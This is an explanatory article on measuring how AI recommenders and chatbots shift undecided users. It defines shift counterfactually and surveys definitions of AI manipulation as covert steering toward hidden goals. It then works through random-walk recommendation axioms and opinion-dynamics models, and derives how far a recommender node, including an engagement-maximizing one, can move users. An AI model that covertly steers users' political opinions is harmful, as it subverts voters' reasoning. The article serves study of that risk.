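# How AI recommenders shift undecided users: opinion-propagation models and axioms against manipulation

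## What does it mean for a recommender to shift an undecided user?

A recommender is a system, such as a social media feed, search engine or chatbot, that selects, ranks or states what a user should see or choose. An opinion-propagation model describes mathematically how opinions pass between people who influence one another. Given the opinions some people already hold, it estimates what the others will come to think. A recommender also influences those others, so the same mathematics might give an estimate of how far it moves them.

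The models start from a social graph, a network whose nodes are people and whose arrows run from each person to those who influence them. Some of these people have a fixed opinion for (+1) or against (−1) something, such as a product, service or political candidate. The rest are undecided, and the model derives a position for each of them from the others, somewhere between −1 and +1. *Trust-Based Recommendation Systems* (Andersen, Borgs and colleagues, 2008) calls this partly labelled graph a voting network, with "voters" for the opinionated people and "nonvoters" for the undecided. These terms don't refer to turnout, so when the model is about a political candidate, a nonvoter may be someone who will vote in the election but hasn't yet chosen whom to support.

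### A ballot and a chatbot

Mia Taylor was torn over the mayor's race before the 2026 primary in Los Angeles. *'Who should I vote for?'*, a New York Times story carried by the Philadelphia Inquirer, describes how she photographed her ballot and asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, whom to vote for. Claude at first declined. Taylor, a self-described liberal Democrat, then asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for help voting strategically. She wanted to keep the Republican, Spencer Pratt, out of the top two places. Claude linked to voter guides, described each race in detail, and advised voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a City Council member.

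In these models, "undecided" means only that a user has no fixed view on one particular question. Taylor had a party and a set of values, but no fixed view on Bass versus Raman. The simplest models also allow only two answers, so they fit a crowded race only after someone has narrowed it to two options. Robert Siebelink, another voter in the story, faced 61 candidates for governor of California and had narrowed them to two Democrats when he asked Claude how to strategize. A two-answer model could represent his choice only from that point.

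Surveys suggest that only a minority of Americans use chatbots for news or political information. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February and found that about four in ten used chatbots to search for information, but only 13% used them to get news. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* found that 15% of registered voters polled in May planned to seek political information from chatbots. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 63% of adults were not comfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate. But on the eve of the midterms, McQue (2026) reported that chatbots were recommending candidates and getting voting facts wrong, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

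### Shift as a counterfactual difference

Did Claude shift Taylor? She might have arrived at Bass through the voter guides alone, or through a friend. A shift is the difference between a user's position with the recommender and the same user's position without it, all else equal:

shift = x(with) − x(without)

Both positions, written x, belong to the same person on the same day. Only one of them occurs, so the other is a counterfactual that someone has to estimate.

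The tempting substitute is change over time. Record the user's position before she opens the app and again afterwards, and subtract. But that difference mixes two things:

x(with) − x(start) = [x(without) − x(start)] + [x(with) − x(without)]

The first bracket is the change that would have happened anyway, and the second is the shift. Suppose two undecided users, Ana and Ben, both start October at 0 and consult a chatbot. During the month, their friends declare support for +, which would have moved both users to +0.5 without the chatbot. Ana ends the month at +0.5, so her shift is 0. Ben ends at 0 because the chatbot's advice held him back, so his shift is −0.5. Comparing only their opinions before and after would incorrectly give a shift of +0.5 for Ana and 0 for Ben.

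Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, make the same objection to treating a person's initial state as the baseline. People change without anyone manipulating them, and many changes are good, as when a news feed keeps a reader informed. The paper points instead to work that estimates "natural shifts", the changes people would undergo without a recommender (the first bracket above).

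Agreement between the advice and the vote is no better as evidence. David Rand, who studies AI persuasion at Cornell, said in the Inquirer that AI tends to mirror its users' biases, and Taylor had asked for progressive sources. Rafael Batista, a postdoctoral fellow at Johns Hopkins, described a related effect in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). He said a chatbot may select things that reinforce an existing lean, leaving the user more confident but not much better informed. This is a real shift, but it strengthens the user's opinion without changing its direction.

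"Without the recommender" also needs to be defined. Carroll and colleagues list several possible baselines: random recommendations, posts in reverse chronological order, a competitor's system, or no platform at all. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia, made the point about ballots, telling the Inquirer that one has to think about the alternative, since few voters will spend hours researching in the county clerk's office. Taylor's shift relative to an evening with printed voter guides could differ a good deal from her shift relative to leaving the mayor's race blank, and neither is the single correct measure.

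Experimenters estimate the counterfactual with a control group. If they randomly assign who talks to the chatbot, the difference between the groups' averages estimates the average shift, although they can't observe any individual's shift. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine studies of this general kind at Google DeepMind, with 10,101 participants. People rated a belief on a scale from 0 to 100, then either discussed the topic with a model instructed to favour one side or read static information cards that also favoured one side, and then rated their belief again. The comparison therefore estimates the effect of a slanted conversation relative to slanted reading, not relative to nothing.

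Chatbot audits measure a recommender's stance, meaning the position it promotes. Miyazaki and Hall, for example, tested chatbots with synthetic voter profiles during Japan's 2026 Lower House election. Because the test involved no real voters, it could not measure whether the chatbots shifted voters.

A propagation model is useful because it lets us estimate what each person's position would be without the recommender. We compute Ben's position with the recommender in the graph, compute it again with the recommender removed, and subtract to find the shift. This estimate is only as good as the graph and the assumptions about how opinions spread through it.

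### Influence, persuasion and manipulation

ChatGPT told Adam Johnson, a West Virginia voter whom NPR interviewed, that it should not try to manipulate his political views but could compare candidates by criteria he chose. Most people would recognise the distinction between manipulating a voter and informing one, but researchers have trouble defining it. Influence is the broadest term and covers any effect on what a person thinks or does, deliberate or not. Persuasion is an attempt to change someone's mind. Akbulut and colleagues describe rational persuasion as persuasion in which the persuader's goals are transparent and the target can weigh the facts and reasons on offer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding, and adds that the distinction from rational persuasion is contentious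 in practice.

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) groups most accounts by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Each kind of account has counterexamples. Nagging commonly counts as manipulative, though a teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing and tricks nobody. Graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking work on the emotions but are not obviously manipulative. Manipulation can also benefit its target.

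Recent AI research mostly defines manipulation as covert. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines it as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective hidden from the user, and *CogManip* (2026) builds a similar definition on work by Carroll and colleagues. This definition is the most useful one for recommenders. It excludes chatbots that nag openly, which is a real drawback, but it fits feeds and rankings, whose users seldom know what the system optimises for.

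On this definition, a shift and a manipulation are different things, but the literature does not always distinguish them. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) treats a significant opinion shift as a sign of successful "persuasion and manipulation". Akbulut and colleagues do distinguish them, and call their measure persuasive efficacy because a change in belief may reflect honest argument as well as manipulative cues. They also found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how well it changed minds, which is some evidence that one is a poor measure of the other.

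### What an opinion model can represent

Carroll and colleagues analyse manipulation along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. An incentive exists when changing the user increases the system's reward in training. To find one, they draw a causal influence diagram, a graph that links the system's actions to its reward. If a path from action to reward runs through the user's beliefs or preferences, the system can gain by altering them. For instance, a feed rewarded for engagement can gain by making its users more predictable. An opinion model can represent this incentive if the modeller adds a reward that depends on users' opinions, which makes it possible to calculate how much the system gains by shifting them.

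Intent is harder to establish. On their account, a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this implies nothing about minds or moral status. One test they discuss is to change how the system's actions affect people and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence. In a basic opinion model, the recommender is a node with a fixed stance, so it cannot adapt. A modeller can replace the node with an optimiser, but the intent is then an assumption of the model and not evidence about any real feed.

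The model leaves out covertness, the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. An arrow's weight doesn't show whether the person at its tail knows about the influence. Suppose Ana knows in one network that the chatbot's maker has a favourite candidate, but doesn't know this in a second network with the same weights. The model gives her the same position in both. Carroll and colleagues would distinguish the two cases by covertness, because they hold that a person who is aware of an influence and meaningfully assents to it is being persuaded. Disclosure might lead Ana to discount the advice, but the model would then include only a smaller weight, not the reason for it.

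A shift captures only part of what it means to harm a user. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, had it not happened. A shift captures the comparison with what would have happened otherwise, but whether Ana's shifted position is worse for her is a value judgement. Carroll and colleagues expect that judgement to be politically fraught, because users left to themselves might have drifted left or right, or become more polarised, and someone would have to decide whether preventing that harmed them. Akbulut and colleagues treat the process of manipulation as a harm, since it subverts a person's reasoning whether or not it succeeds, so a shift of zero does not rule out attempted manipulation.

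### Predicting and advising

A propagation model can predict what undecided people will think, or it can serve as a rule for what to advise them. Andersen and colleagues move from the first use to the second within a page. They begin with a person who wants to estimate whether she would like an item. Offline, she would ask her friends, who might ask theirs, and she would form an opinion from their answers. Their systems imitate that process and then recommend +, − or 0. The best known of these systems, the random-walk rule, follows arrows at random from the undecided user and recommends whichever opinion it is more likely to reach first.

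Prediction and advice are judged by different standards. If a model puts Ben at −0.3 and he comes out firmly for +, the prediction was wrong. Advice to choose − could still be sound, because Ben is free to ignore it and its merit depends on whether the rule handled the opinions of the people he relies on in a defensible way.

For Andersen and colleagues, an arrow from one person to another represents trust. *Group Recommendations* (Lev and Tennenholtz, 2017) extends the theory to joint advice for a group, such as friends choosing a restaurant, but uses the arrow to represent influence. It is more natural to base advice on trust and predictions on influence. The difference may be slight among friends, but it matters when the graph includes a recommender, because a feed can influence Ana every day even if she doesn't trust it at all.

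### Axioms and what theorems about them prove

Axioms apply to advice, whereas measuring a shift requires prediction. An axiom here is a property that a recommendation rule must have on every possible network, so failing on a single network disqualifies the rule. One axiom in Andersen and colleagues, symmetry, requires, among other things, that if every + voter became a − voter and vice versa, each recommendation would flip too. A rule that broke ties in favour of + would fail it. Lev and Tennenholtz describe the approach as stating the goals of a system first and then finding the systems that achieve them.

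An impossibility theorem shows that no rule satisfies every axiom on a list. Andersen and colleagues prove one for a list of five axioms and show that any four of them are compatible, so a designer has to give up at least one but can choose which. A uniqueness theorem shows that exactly one rule satisfies a list. Proving it requires showing that the rule meets the axioms and that any other rule meeting them would give the same recommendation as that rule on every network. Andersen and colleagues prove this for the random-walk rule, using a different list. Anyone who accepts that list must therefore accept the random-walk rule's recommendations, though the theorem doesn't justify the list itself.

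The axioms might protect undecided users because a recommender with no choices left could not favour a candidate of its own. This is an inference, since both papers aimed to produce well-founded recommendations, not to restrain the recommender. When Andersen and colleagues discuss manipulation, they mean users lying about their votes or trust links to sway the recommendations that others receive. They call a system incentive compatible if such lying cannot succeed.

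Two questions remain open. Can a model of opinion spread measure how far a recommender moves undecided people when we can't observe what they would have thought without it? And which axioms would prevent a recommender that follows them from steering those people?

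## How does a random walk turn other people's opinions into a prediction for an undecided user?

The random-walk rule works on a voting network, which Andersen and colleagues write as G = (N, V+, V−, E). N is the set of people, V+ and V− are the sets of + and − voters, and E is the collection of arrows between people. No arrow runs from a person to themselves, but several may run from one person to another, and these repeated arrows act as weights. If Ana has two arrows to her sister and one to a colleague, her sister counts twice as much as the colleague.

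### The algorithm

The algorithm gives each person v a number r(v) between −1 and +1.

1. Find every undecided person from whom no chain of arrows leads to a voter. Set r = 0 for all of them.
2. Set r = +1 for every + voter and r = −1 for every − voter.
3. For each remaining undecided person, require r to equal the average of r over the people they point to, counting repeated arrows each time.
4. Solve all these equations together. Advise the user + if their r is positive, − if it is negative, and 0 if it is zero.

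The third step produces one linear equation for each unknown, so a computer can solve the system quickly. Arrows that leave a voter don't affect the result, because a voter's opinion is already fixed. The first step prevents ambiguity. Without it, if two undecided people pointed only to each other, the averaging condition would require only that their numbers be equal, so any shared number would satisfy it.

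The advice depends only on the sign of r, so users at +0.01 and +0.9 both receive +. A prediction uses the value of r itself as the user's position x.

### Why the average is a difference of two chances

The algorithm can be described with a random walk, although its definition doesn't use one. A token starts at an undecided user and follows one of that user's outgoing arrows, chosen uniformly at random. It keeps moving this way until it reaches a voter. The probability that it reaches a + voter is p, and the probability that it reaches a − voter is q. The sum p + q can be less than 1, because the token may get stuck at a user with no outgoing arrows or circle forever in a group with no route to a voter.

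If Ana has k arrows, the token follows each with probability 1/k and then behaves like a token that started at the person it reaches. Ana's p is therefore the average of p over the people she points to, and the same is true of q and of p − q. The value of p − q is 1 for a + voter, −1 for a − voter, and 0 for a person with no route to a voter. Thus p − q satisfies every equation in the algorithm.

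That makes p − q a solution, but r is guaranteed to equal it only if there is no other solution. Andersen and colleagues prove there is no other using the fact that the token is certain to end up either at a voter or among the people with no route to one. Another proof avoids probability. If there were two solutions, their difference d would be 0 at voters and at people with no route to one, and everywhere else it would be the average of its values at the people pointed to. An average can equal the largest value only if all its terms do, so if someone with a route to a voter has the largest d, everyone they point to has it too. The same is true at each step along the route, so the voter at the end also has the largest d, which must therefore be 0. The smallest d is 0 by the same reasoning, so the two solutions are identical.

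Subtracting q from p loses some information. A user with p = 0.55 and q = 0.45 and a user with p = 0.1 and q = 0 both have position 0.1, but the first user's random walk reaches the two opinions almost equally often, while the second's rarely reaches anyone with an opinion. The recommendation is + in both cases, but a forecaster would want to see p and q separately before trusting the 0.1.

### Ana and Ben

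Suppose that Ana relies on two people, a + voter and Ben. Ben relies on Ana and on a − voter. Writing a and b for their positions, the algorithm gives

a = (1 + b)/2 and b = (a − 1)/2.

Substituting b into the equation for a gives a = (a + 1)/4, so a = 1/3 and b = −1/3. The rule recommends + to Ana and − to Ben.

Following the token gives the same result. From Ana, it goes straight to the + voter half the time. A quarter of the time it goes to Ben and then to the − voter, and the other quarter it goes to Ben and back to Ana, where the walk restarts. So p = 1/2 + p/4, which gives p = 2/3 and q = 1/3. Ana's own + contact has twice the weight of Ben's − contact, whose opinion reaches her only through Ben.

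A person's prediction can also change when their own contacts stay the same. If Ana gains a second + voter, so that a = (2 + b)/3, and Ben's arrows don't change, Ana rises to 0.6 and Ben rises from −1/3 to −0.2.

### Repeated averaging

The random walk counts as a prediction only if it is linked to how people behave, because opinions don't actually spread through tokens. Three well-known models of how people update their opinions provide that link, and all three give the same ±1/3.

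The simplest opinion-propagation model is DeGroot's, from 1974. *Opinion maximization in social networks* (Gionis, Terzi and Tsaparas, 2013) describes it as people repeatedly adopting the average opinion of their friends. If everyone does this, they usually reach consensus. *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (Ghaderi and Srikant) notes that when influence runs both ways along every link, each person's initial opinion affects the consensus in proportion to their number of links. On some networks, such as a ring with an even number of people, opinions may never settle.

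Ghaderi and Srikant show that opinions in a connected network converge to a single equilibrium if at least one person is stubborn, meaning they never update their opinion. Each person's final opinion is a weighted average of the stubborn people's opinions, and the weight on each stubborn person is the chance that a random walk reaches them before any other stubborn person. If the voters are the stubborn people, this average is the random-walk rule's prediction. The starting opinions of people who aren't stubborn have no effect on the equilibrium.

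For example, in each round Ana and Ben both replace their position with the average of their two contacts' positions from the round before. The table shows how their positions change from two starts, one with both neutral and one with each firmly on the "wrong" side.

| Round | Ana, Ben (neutral start) | Ana, Ben (opposed start) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| 1 | 0.5, −0.5 | 1, −1 |
| 2 | 0.25, −0.25 | 0, 0 |
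| 3 | 0.375, −0.375 | 0.5, −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.313, −0.313 | 0.25, −0.25 |
| 5 | 0.344, −0.344 | 0.375, −0.375 |

Both columns approach ±1/3, alternately overshooting and undershooting, and the error halves each round. Ghaderi and Srikant prove that the error always shrinks at least geometrically, at a rate set by the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of influences among people who are not fully stubborn. For Ana and Ben, that eigenvalue is 1/2.

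Opinions can take much longer to settle in larger networks. Ghaderi and Srikant find that if everyone is linked to everyone and the number of fully stubborn people stays the same, the time to get close to equilibrium grows in proportion to the population. If everyone listens only to one fully stubborn person at the centre, the time doesn't grow with the population. This limits the use of the random-walk number for forecasting an election, because it describes where opinions end up, and polling day may come before they settle.

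Ghaderi and Srikant also give an electrical version for networks where influence runs both ways between undecided people. Each link is an identical resistor, and each stubborn person is a battery terminal held at a voltage equal to their opinion. Each person's equilibrium opinion is then the voltage at their node. Ana and Ben sit on a line of three resistors between +1 and −1 volts. The 2-volt drop divides evenly, with 2/3 of a volt across each resistor, so Ana is at +1/3 and Ben is at −1/3.

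### Attachment to a first opinion

It seems implausible that undecided people forget their starting point entirely. The Friedkin-Johnsen model, a widely used extension of DeGroot's, lets each person keep some attachment to it. The update for person i is

x_i(t+1) = λ_i x_i(0) + (1 − λ_i) Σ_j m_ij x_j(t).

Here λ_i, between 0 and 1, is the person's stubbornness, and m_ij is the share of i's social influence that comes from j, with the shares adding up to 1. At λ = 1 a person never moves, and at λ = 0 the update is DeGroot's. In matrix form, with Λ holding the stubbornness values on its diagonal, M the influence shares and I the identity matrix, the equilibrium is

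x* = [I − (I − Λ)M]⁻¹ Λ x(0).

According to *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* (Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues, 2024), the equilibrium is unique and stable if and only if every user either has some stubbornness or is influenced, directly or through a chain of others, by someone who does. In a voting network where only the voters are stubborn, this means every undecided person must have a route to a voter. The random-walk algorithm sets those without one to 0 in its first step.

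The formula can also be read as a random walk. Ristache, Spaeh and Tsourakakis (2024), in *Wiser than the Wisest of Crowds*, describe a walk that stops at each person it visits with probability equal to that person's stubbornness, and otherwise moves on to one of their influences. A person's equilibrium opinion is the expected initial opinion of whoever a walk starting from them stops at. Gionis and colleagues express the same idea by giving each person a copy that holds their original opinion, and a walk that enters a copy never leaves. If voters have stubbornness λ = 1 and undecided people have λ = 0, a walk stops at the first voter it reaches, as in the random-walk rule.

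Attachment pulls Ana and Ben back towards their initial opinions. Suppose they both start at 0 with λ = 1/3, while the voters stay fully stubborn. The equations become a = (1 + b)/3 and b = (a − 1)/3, and the positions shrink from ±1/3 to ±1/4, since some walks now stop at Ana or Ben, who started neutral. If Ana had begun with a lean of −0.5, she would end at 1/16 and Ben at −5/16. Her initial lean nearly cancels the influence of her + friend. Predictions from this model therefore require undecided people's initial opinions, which the random-walk rule doesn't use. The 1/3 comes from a common version of the model with no separate stubbornness values, in which everyone weighs their own first opinion the same as each contact's. *Efficient Algorithms for Relevant Quantities of Friedkin-Johnsen Opinion Dynamics Model* (Wang, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) shows that in this version the walk stops at a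 person with d contacts with probability 1/(1 + d).

Wang and colleagues also make the calculation fast enough for a large platform. Their method passes small corrections between neighbours until the remaining error is within a chosen percentage, whereas inverting the matrix directly takes time proportional to the cube of the number of people. They run the method on networks of more than ten million people.

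In the model of Gionis and colleagues, people average opinions because each person minimises the sum of two terms. The first is the squared gap between the opinion they express and the one they hold inside. The second is the total of the squared gaps between their expressed opinion and each contact's, with each gap weighted by the strength of the tie. The opinion that minimises this sum is a weighted average of the person's inner opinion and their contacts' expressed opinions. When everyone expresses their own weighted average, nobody can reduce their sum by changing alone. If the gaps were not squared, the best choice would be a weighted median, which behaves much more like a majority vote.

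### Copying one person at a time

In the voter model, everyone holds either + or −, and from time to time each person copies the opinion of a randomly chosen contact instead of averaging. *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents* (2018) traces the model to Clifford and Sudbury (1973) and Holley and Liggett (1975), and cites Mobilia (2003) for the idea of adding stubborn people. Yildiz and colleagues (2013) later studied where in the network to place stubborn people for the greatest effect.

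Ana's opinion today is the one she picked up the last time she copied someone. If she copied Ben, his opinion came from the last person he had copied before then, and so on. *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* (Acemoglu, Como and colleagues, 2010) uses this argument to show that the trail back through time is a random walk that ends when it reaches a stubborn person. Ana holds + exactly when her trail ends at a + voter. In the long run that has probability 2/3, so her expected opinion is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. The paper also includes a simulation of the Ana and Ben network, with two ordinary people in a line between two stubborn ones. The time averages of the ordinary people's opinions quickly approach the same weights, two-thirds on the nearer stubborn person and one-third on the farther.

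The voter model gives Ana and Ben the same average opinions as the DeGroot model. In the DeGroot model, Ana settles at a mild +1/3 and Ben at a mild −1/3, whereas in the voter model each keeps switching between full support and full opposition as they copy others. Finding Ben firmly for + would therefore contradict the DeGroot model. In the voter model he is for + a third of the time, so a single observation provides little evidence, and a test would need many observations of Ben, or observations of many people like him.

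The two models also give different results for pairs of people. Suppose that Ana and Ben update equally often. In the long run, the voter model spends a third of its time with both for +, a third with Ana for + and Ben for −, and a third with both for −. They agree two-thirds of the time, whereas two independent people with the same individual chances would agree only four-ninths of the time. They agree more often because their trails can meet and then continue as one. In the averaging model, by contrast, an observer would see Ana and Ben on opposite sides forever. The walk gives the right average for each person in both models, but those averages are not enough to forecast how many people will end up on each side.

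Acemoglu and colleagues model both copying and averaging with a trust parameter θ. When one person meets another, she moves a fraction θ of the way towards the other's opinion, so θ = 1 is the voter model. For one person between two equally influential stubborn people at −1 and +1, the long-run average is 0 whatever θ is. The variance, after rescaling their formula to run from −1 to +1, is θ/(2 − θ), which is close to 0 for someone who shifts only slightly at each meeting and 1 for someone who copies outright. We therefore can't tell from average positions alone whether a person shifts slightly or copies outright.

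### Thresholds and majorities

In all three models, a person's expected next opinion is a weighted average of current opinions and, in the Friedkin-Johnsen model, their own initial opinion. The random walk works because the expected opinion after a random step along an arrow is also a weighted average, whether opinions are graded or all-or-nothing. The walk generally doesn't work for models in which people respond to the balance of opinion around them in some other way. Evidence is needed to determine whether real people average opinions, copy someone else's or follow the majority.

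Threshold models are one example. In the linear-threshold model, people are either inactive or active, and someone becomes active once the active share of their contacts reaches a personal threshold. Gionis and colleagues consider such models suited to the adoption of products but not to opinions, because opinions come in degrees and people keep influencing one another instead of switching once. Suppose "active" means support for +, only the + voter starts active, and Ana's and Ben's thresholds are random numbers between 0 and 1. Half of Ana's contacts are active, so she joins with probability 1/2. Ben can join only after Ana has, and then does so with probability 1/2, which makes his overall chance 1/4. The random walk gave Ana 2/3 and Ben 1/3. Under thresholds, Ben can't help persuade Ana, because he never supports + before she does.

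Majority models fail in another way, because the network alone may not determine an outcome. *Majority-based Preference Diffusion on Social Networks* (Zehmakan, 2024) describes a two-option version in which a person switches only when more than half of their contacts disagree with them. Ana and Ben have two contacts each, so each switches only if both contacts disagree. If both start at +, nothing changes, because Ana's contacts agree with her and Ben's are split. Nothing changes if both start at −, or if Ana starts at + and Ben at −. The result therefore depends on where they start, whereas under DeGroot averaging the starting point had no lasting effect. The majority model can also alternate between two states forever when everyone updates at the same time, as Zehmakan notes. For example, two people who listen only to each other and start on opposite sides will swap opinions in every round.

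A majority rule also ignores the size of each majority. Suppose that Ana instead relies on three undecided friends, two of whom each have two + contacts and one − contact, while the third has three − contacts. Andersen and colleagues define a majority-of-majorities rule for networks without loops, and compare this kind of structure to a US presidential election, in which voters choose electors and electors choose the president. Under that rule, two of the three friends come out at +, so Ana's recommendation is +. The random walk gives the friends scores of 1/3, 1/3 and −1, which average −1/9, so her recommendation is −, matching the opinion of five of the nine contacts.

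A rule that ignores the size of a majority can let a small, well-placed group decide the outcome. Zehmakan studies a majority process in which people rank more than two alternatives, and finds networks of n people where getting about √n of them (a thousand in a network of a million) to put an alternative first guarantees that everyone eventually does. He also studies a version in which each person sometimes copies a random contact's whole ranking. In that version, the chance that everyone ends up with a given ranking is proportional to the number of links held by the people who start with it, so a small group has no more influence than its share of the links.

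Stubborn people are harder to analyse without a random walk. *Voter and Majority Dynamics with Biased and Stubborn Agents* (2020) cites earlier work that used random walks to study the voter model with stubborn people, but it uses mean-field methods for majority rule, in which people sample two others at random and switch if both disagree with them. These methods track the share of a very large population that holds each opinion. They can forecast how many undecided people will favour +, but not whether Ana will.

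## How far can a recommender move users when it is one more source of opinion in the network?

The networks so far have contained only people. Sprenger and colleagues extend the Friedkin-Johnsen model by adding the recommender as an artificial user, whose opinion is the position of whatever item it recommends. The other users don't influence this node, so Sprenger and colleagues drop its updating equation and keep only its effect on everyone else:

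x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + Λx(0).

Here x(t) lists the users' positions, u(t) is the recommender's stance, and Λ holds the users' stubbornness values. The matrix A holds the weights users give one another, and B lists the weight each user gives the recommender. For an undecided user with no stubbornness, the entry in B is the attention weight w, the share of influence on that user that comes directly from the recommender. Other people's opinions make up the remaining 1 − w, so a larger w reduces their influence.

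In this version, the recommender presents the same stance to every user. Sprenger and colleagues compare it to a TV news channel, which must choose one item at a time for all its viewers, and to a platform that shows the same items to a group of similar users.

### The reachable range

If the stance stays at u, positions settle at

x* = (I − A)⁻¹(Bu + Λx(0)).

No entry of (I − A)⁻¹B is negative, so raising u never lowers anyone's position. Sprenger and colleagues measure opinions from 0 to 1, so they get each user's lowest and highest reachable positions by setting u to 0 and to 1:

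lower bound = (I − A)⁻¹Λx(0)

upper bound = (I − A)⁻¹(B + Λx(0)).

They suggest using these bounds to assess how susceptible a network is to manipulation. The difference between the bounds is (I − A)⁻¹B = B + AB + A²B + …. The first term is the chance that a random walk from the user goes straight to the recommender, the second is the chance that it visits one other person first, and so on. The total is the absorption probability h, the chance that the walk ends at the recommender and not at an opinionated person. The width of a user's reachable range is therefore h on a scale from 0 to 1, and 2h on a scale from −1 to +1.

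A user's position is then x = hu + c, where c is the contribution of the human voters. As before, c is the chance that a walk reaches a + voter minus the chance that it reaches a − voter, but some walks now end at the recommender instead.

Earlier work used the same quantity to measure the influence of a stubborn person. *The harmonic influence in social networks and its distributed computation* (2016) sets a stubborn leader's opinion to 1 and the opposing source's to 0, then adds up everyone's final opinions. Apart from the leader's own 1, that sum is the total of h over all users. *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents* defines harmonic influence centrality as the change in the average non-stubborn opinion when one agent flips from 0 to 1, which is the average of h. *Message passing optimization of Harmonic Influence Centrality* (2013) looks for where in a network a stubborn agent would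 have the most influence. In these calculations, a recommender is a stubborn agent with an unusually large number of listeners.

### Ana and Ben with a chatbot

Suppose Ana and Ben both start consulting a chatbot and give it an attention weight of 0.2. Ana's remaining 0.8 is split equally between her + voter and Ben, and Ben's is split equally between Ana and his − voter. Their positions satisfy

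a = 0.2u + 0.4 + 0.4b and b = 0.2u + 0.4a − 0.4,

which gives a = u/3 + 2/7 and b = u/3 − 2/7.

A walk from Ana goes to the chatbot with probability 0.2 and to Ben with probability 0.4, and from Ben it has the same chance h of ending at the chatbot. So h = 0.2 + 0.4h, which gives h = 1/3 for both of them. This is more than the fifth of their attention that each gives the chatbot, because each also hears its stance through the other. If the chatbot could give them different stances, its answers to Ana would account for 0.238 of her h of 0.333, and its answers to Ben for the other 0.095.

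| Chatbot's stance | Ana's position | Ana's shift | Ben's position | Ben's shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 0.333 | – | −0.333 | – |
| −1 | −0.048 | −0.381 | −0.619 | −0.286 |
| 0 | 0.286 | −0.048 | −0.286 | +0.048 |
| +1 | 0.619 | +0.286 | 0.048 | +0.381 |

With a stance of +1, the chatbot moves Ben from −0.333 to 0.048, so the random-walk rule applied to this network would now recommend + to him instead of −. If both users start from the positions they held without the chatbot and update in rounds, Ben is still slightly negative after the second round and turns positive in the third.

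A neutral chatbot also shifts both users, because some of the attention they give it would otherwise go to their friends. Ana's shift would be zero if the chatbot's stance were 1/7, and Ben's if it were −1/7, so no single stance leaves both of them where they would have been. The absorption probability therefore measures how much control the recommender has over a user's position. To find the shift, we also need the stance and the user's position without the recommender.

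### When the recommender can choose the advice

A recommender can make a user's position either positive or negative if h is larger than the size of c. For Ana and Ben, h is 1/3, which is only slightly larger than the size of c, 2/7, so the chatbot can do this only by taking a strong position. Ben's position turns positive only if u is above 6/7, and Ana's turns negative only if u is below −6/7.

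For this network, a general attention weight w gives h = 2w/(1 + w) and a human contribution of size (1 − w)/(3 − w). h exceeds the size of the human contribution when w is above about 0.17. At w = 0.1, Ana's range is 0.13 to 0.49, so no stance the recommender takes could change her advice. At w = 0.5, her range is −0.47 to 0.87, so its stance could change her advice.

The chatbot can get both users to + or both to −, but it can't make them swap sides, even by taking a different stance with each. If it argues for − with Ana and for + with Ben, Ana ends at 0.143 and Ben at −0.143, because each passes some of what the chatbot told them on to the other.

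### Undecided people who reach no voter

The random-walk rule gives 0 to undecided people who have no route to a voter. If such a group can reach the recommender, every walk from it eventually ends there, so h = 1 however small the attention weight is. For example, if two people each put a weight of 0.01 on a chatbot and 0.99 on each other, their equilibrium opinion x satisfies x = 0.01u + 0.99x, where u is the chatbot's stance. This gives x = u, so both fully adopt that stance, but they need about 69 rounds to move halfway to it.

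This result depends heavily on the assumption that undecided people have no attachment to their first opinion. If both users have a stubbornness of 0.1 and divide the remaining 0.9 of their weight as before, h falls from 1 to about 0.08. Most walks now stop at one of the two users' first opinions before they reach the chatbot, as in the random walk that *Opinion Dynamics with Varying Susceptibility to Persuasion* (2018) describes. People who are isolated from voters are therefore easy to move only if they have very little attachment to their first opinion. *On Online Control of Opinion Dynamics* (2026) treats users' susceptibility to a planner as unknown, which is more realistic than assuming that anyone can determine h from a real network.

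### Recommenders that seek engagement

A real recommender may change its stance from day to day. In the linear model, the bounds still hold in the long run, even if each user gets a different stance. A higher stance never lowers anyone's position, so no sequence of stances can push a user higher than always recommending +1. The recommender's goal determines where in the range each user ends up. The width of the range depends on the network and the attention weights. Both are fixed here, but a recommender that suggests new contacts could change them.

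Sprenger and colleagues study a recommender designed only to maximize engagement. They assume confirmation bias, meaning that users are less likely to engage with an item the further its position is from their own. Because the penalty for distance is squared, recommending the users' current average opinion maximizes immediate engagement. This policy requires no knowledge of the network.

The recommender then passes on users' opinions instead of promoting one of its own. A random walk that reaches the recommender jumps to a randomly chosen user and continues. Sprenger and colleagues prove that the system again behaves like a Friedkin-Johnsen model, and that everyone's final opinion lies between the lowest and highest initial opinions. For Ana and Ben, the average opinion is 0 by symmetry, so they settle at 0.286 and −0.286, slightly closer together than without the chatbot.

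They compared this policy with one that knows the whole network and plans 50 steps ahead, in 1,000 simulations of 20 users with random opinions and links. They measured each user's shift against a run of the same network without a recommender. In the sparsest networks, the average shift was only 0.5%, but the largest was over 92.5% with planning and 91.6% without it. Shifts were much smaller in denser networks. The maximum is hard to interpret because it is a percentage of the user's position without the recommender, on a scale from 0 to 1. A user who ended at 0.0385 instead of 0.02 would count as a 92.5% shift.

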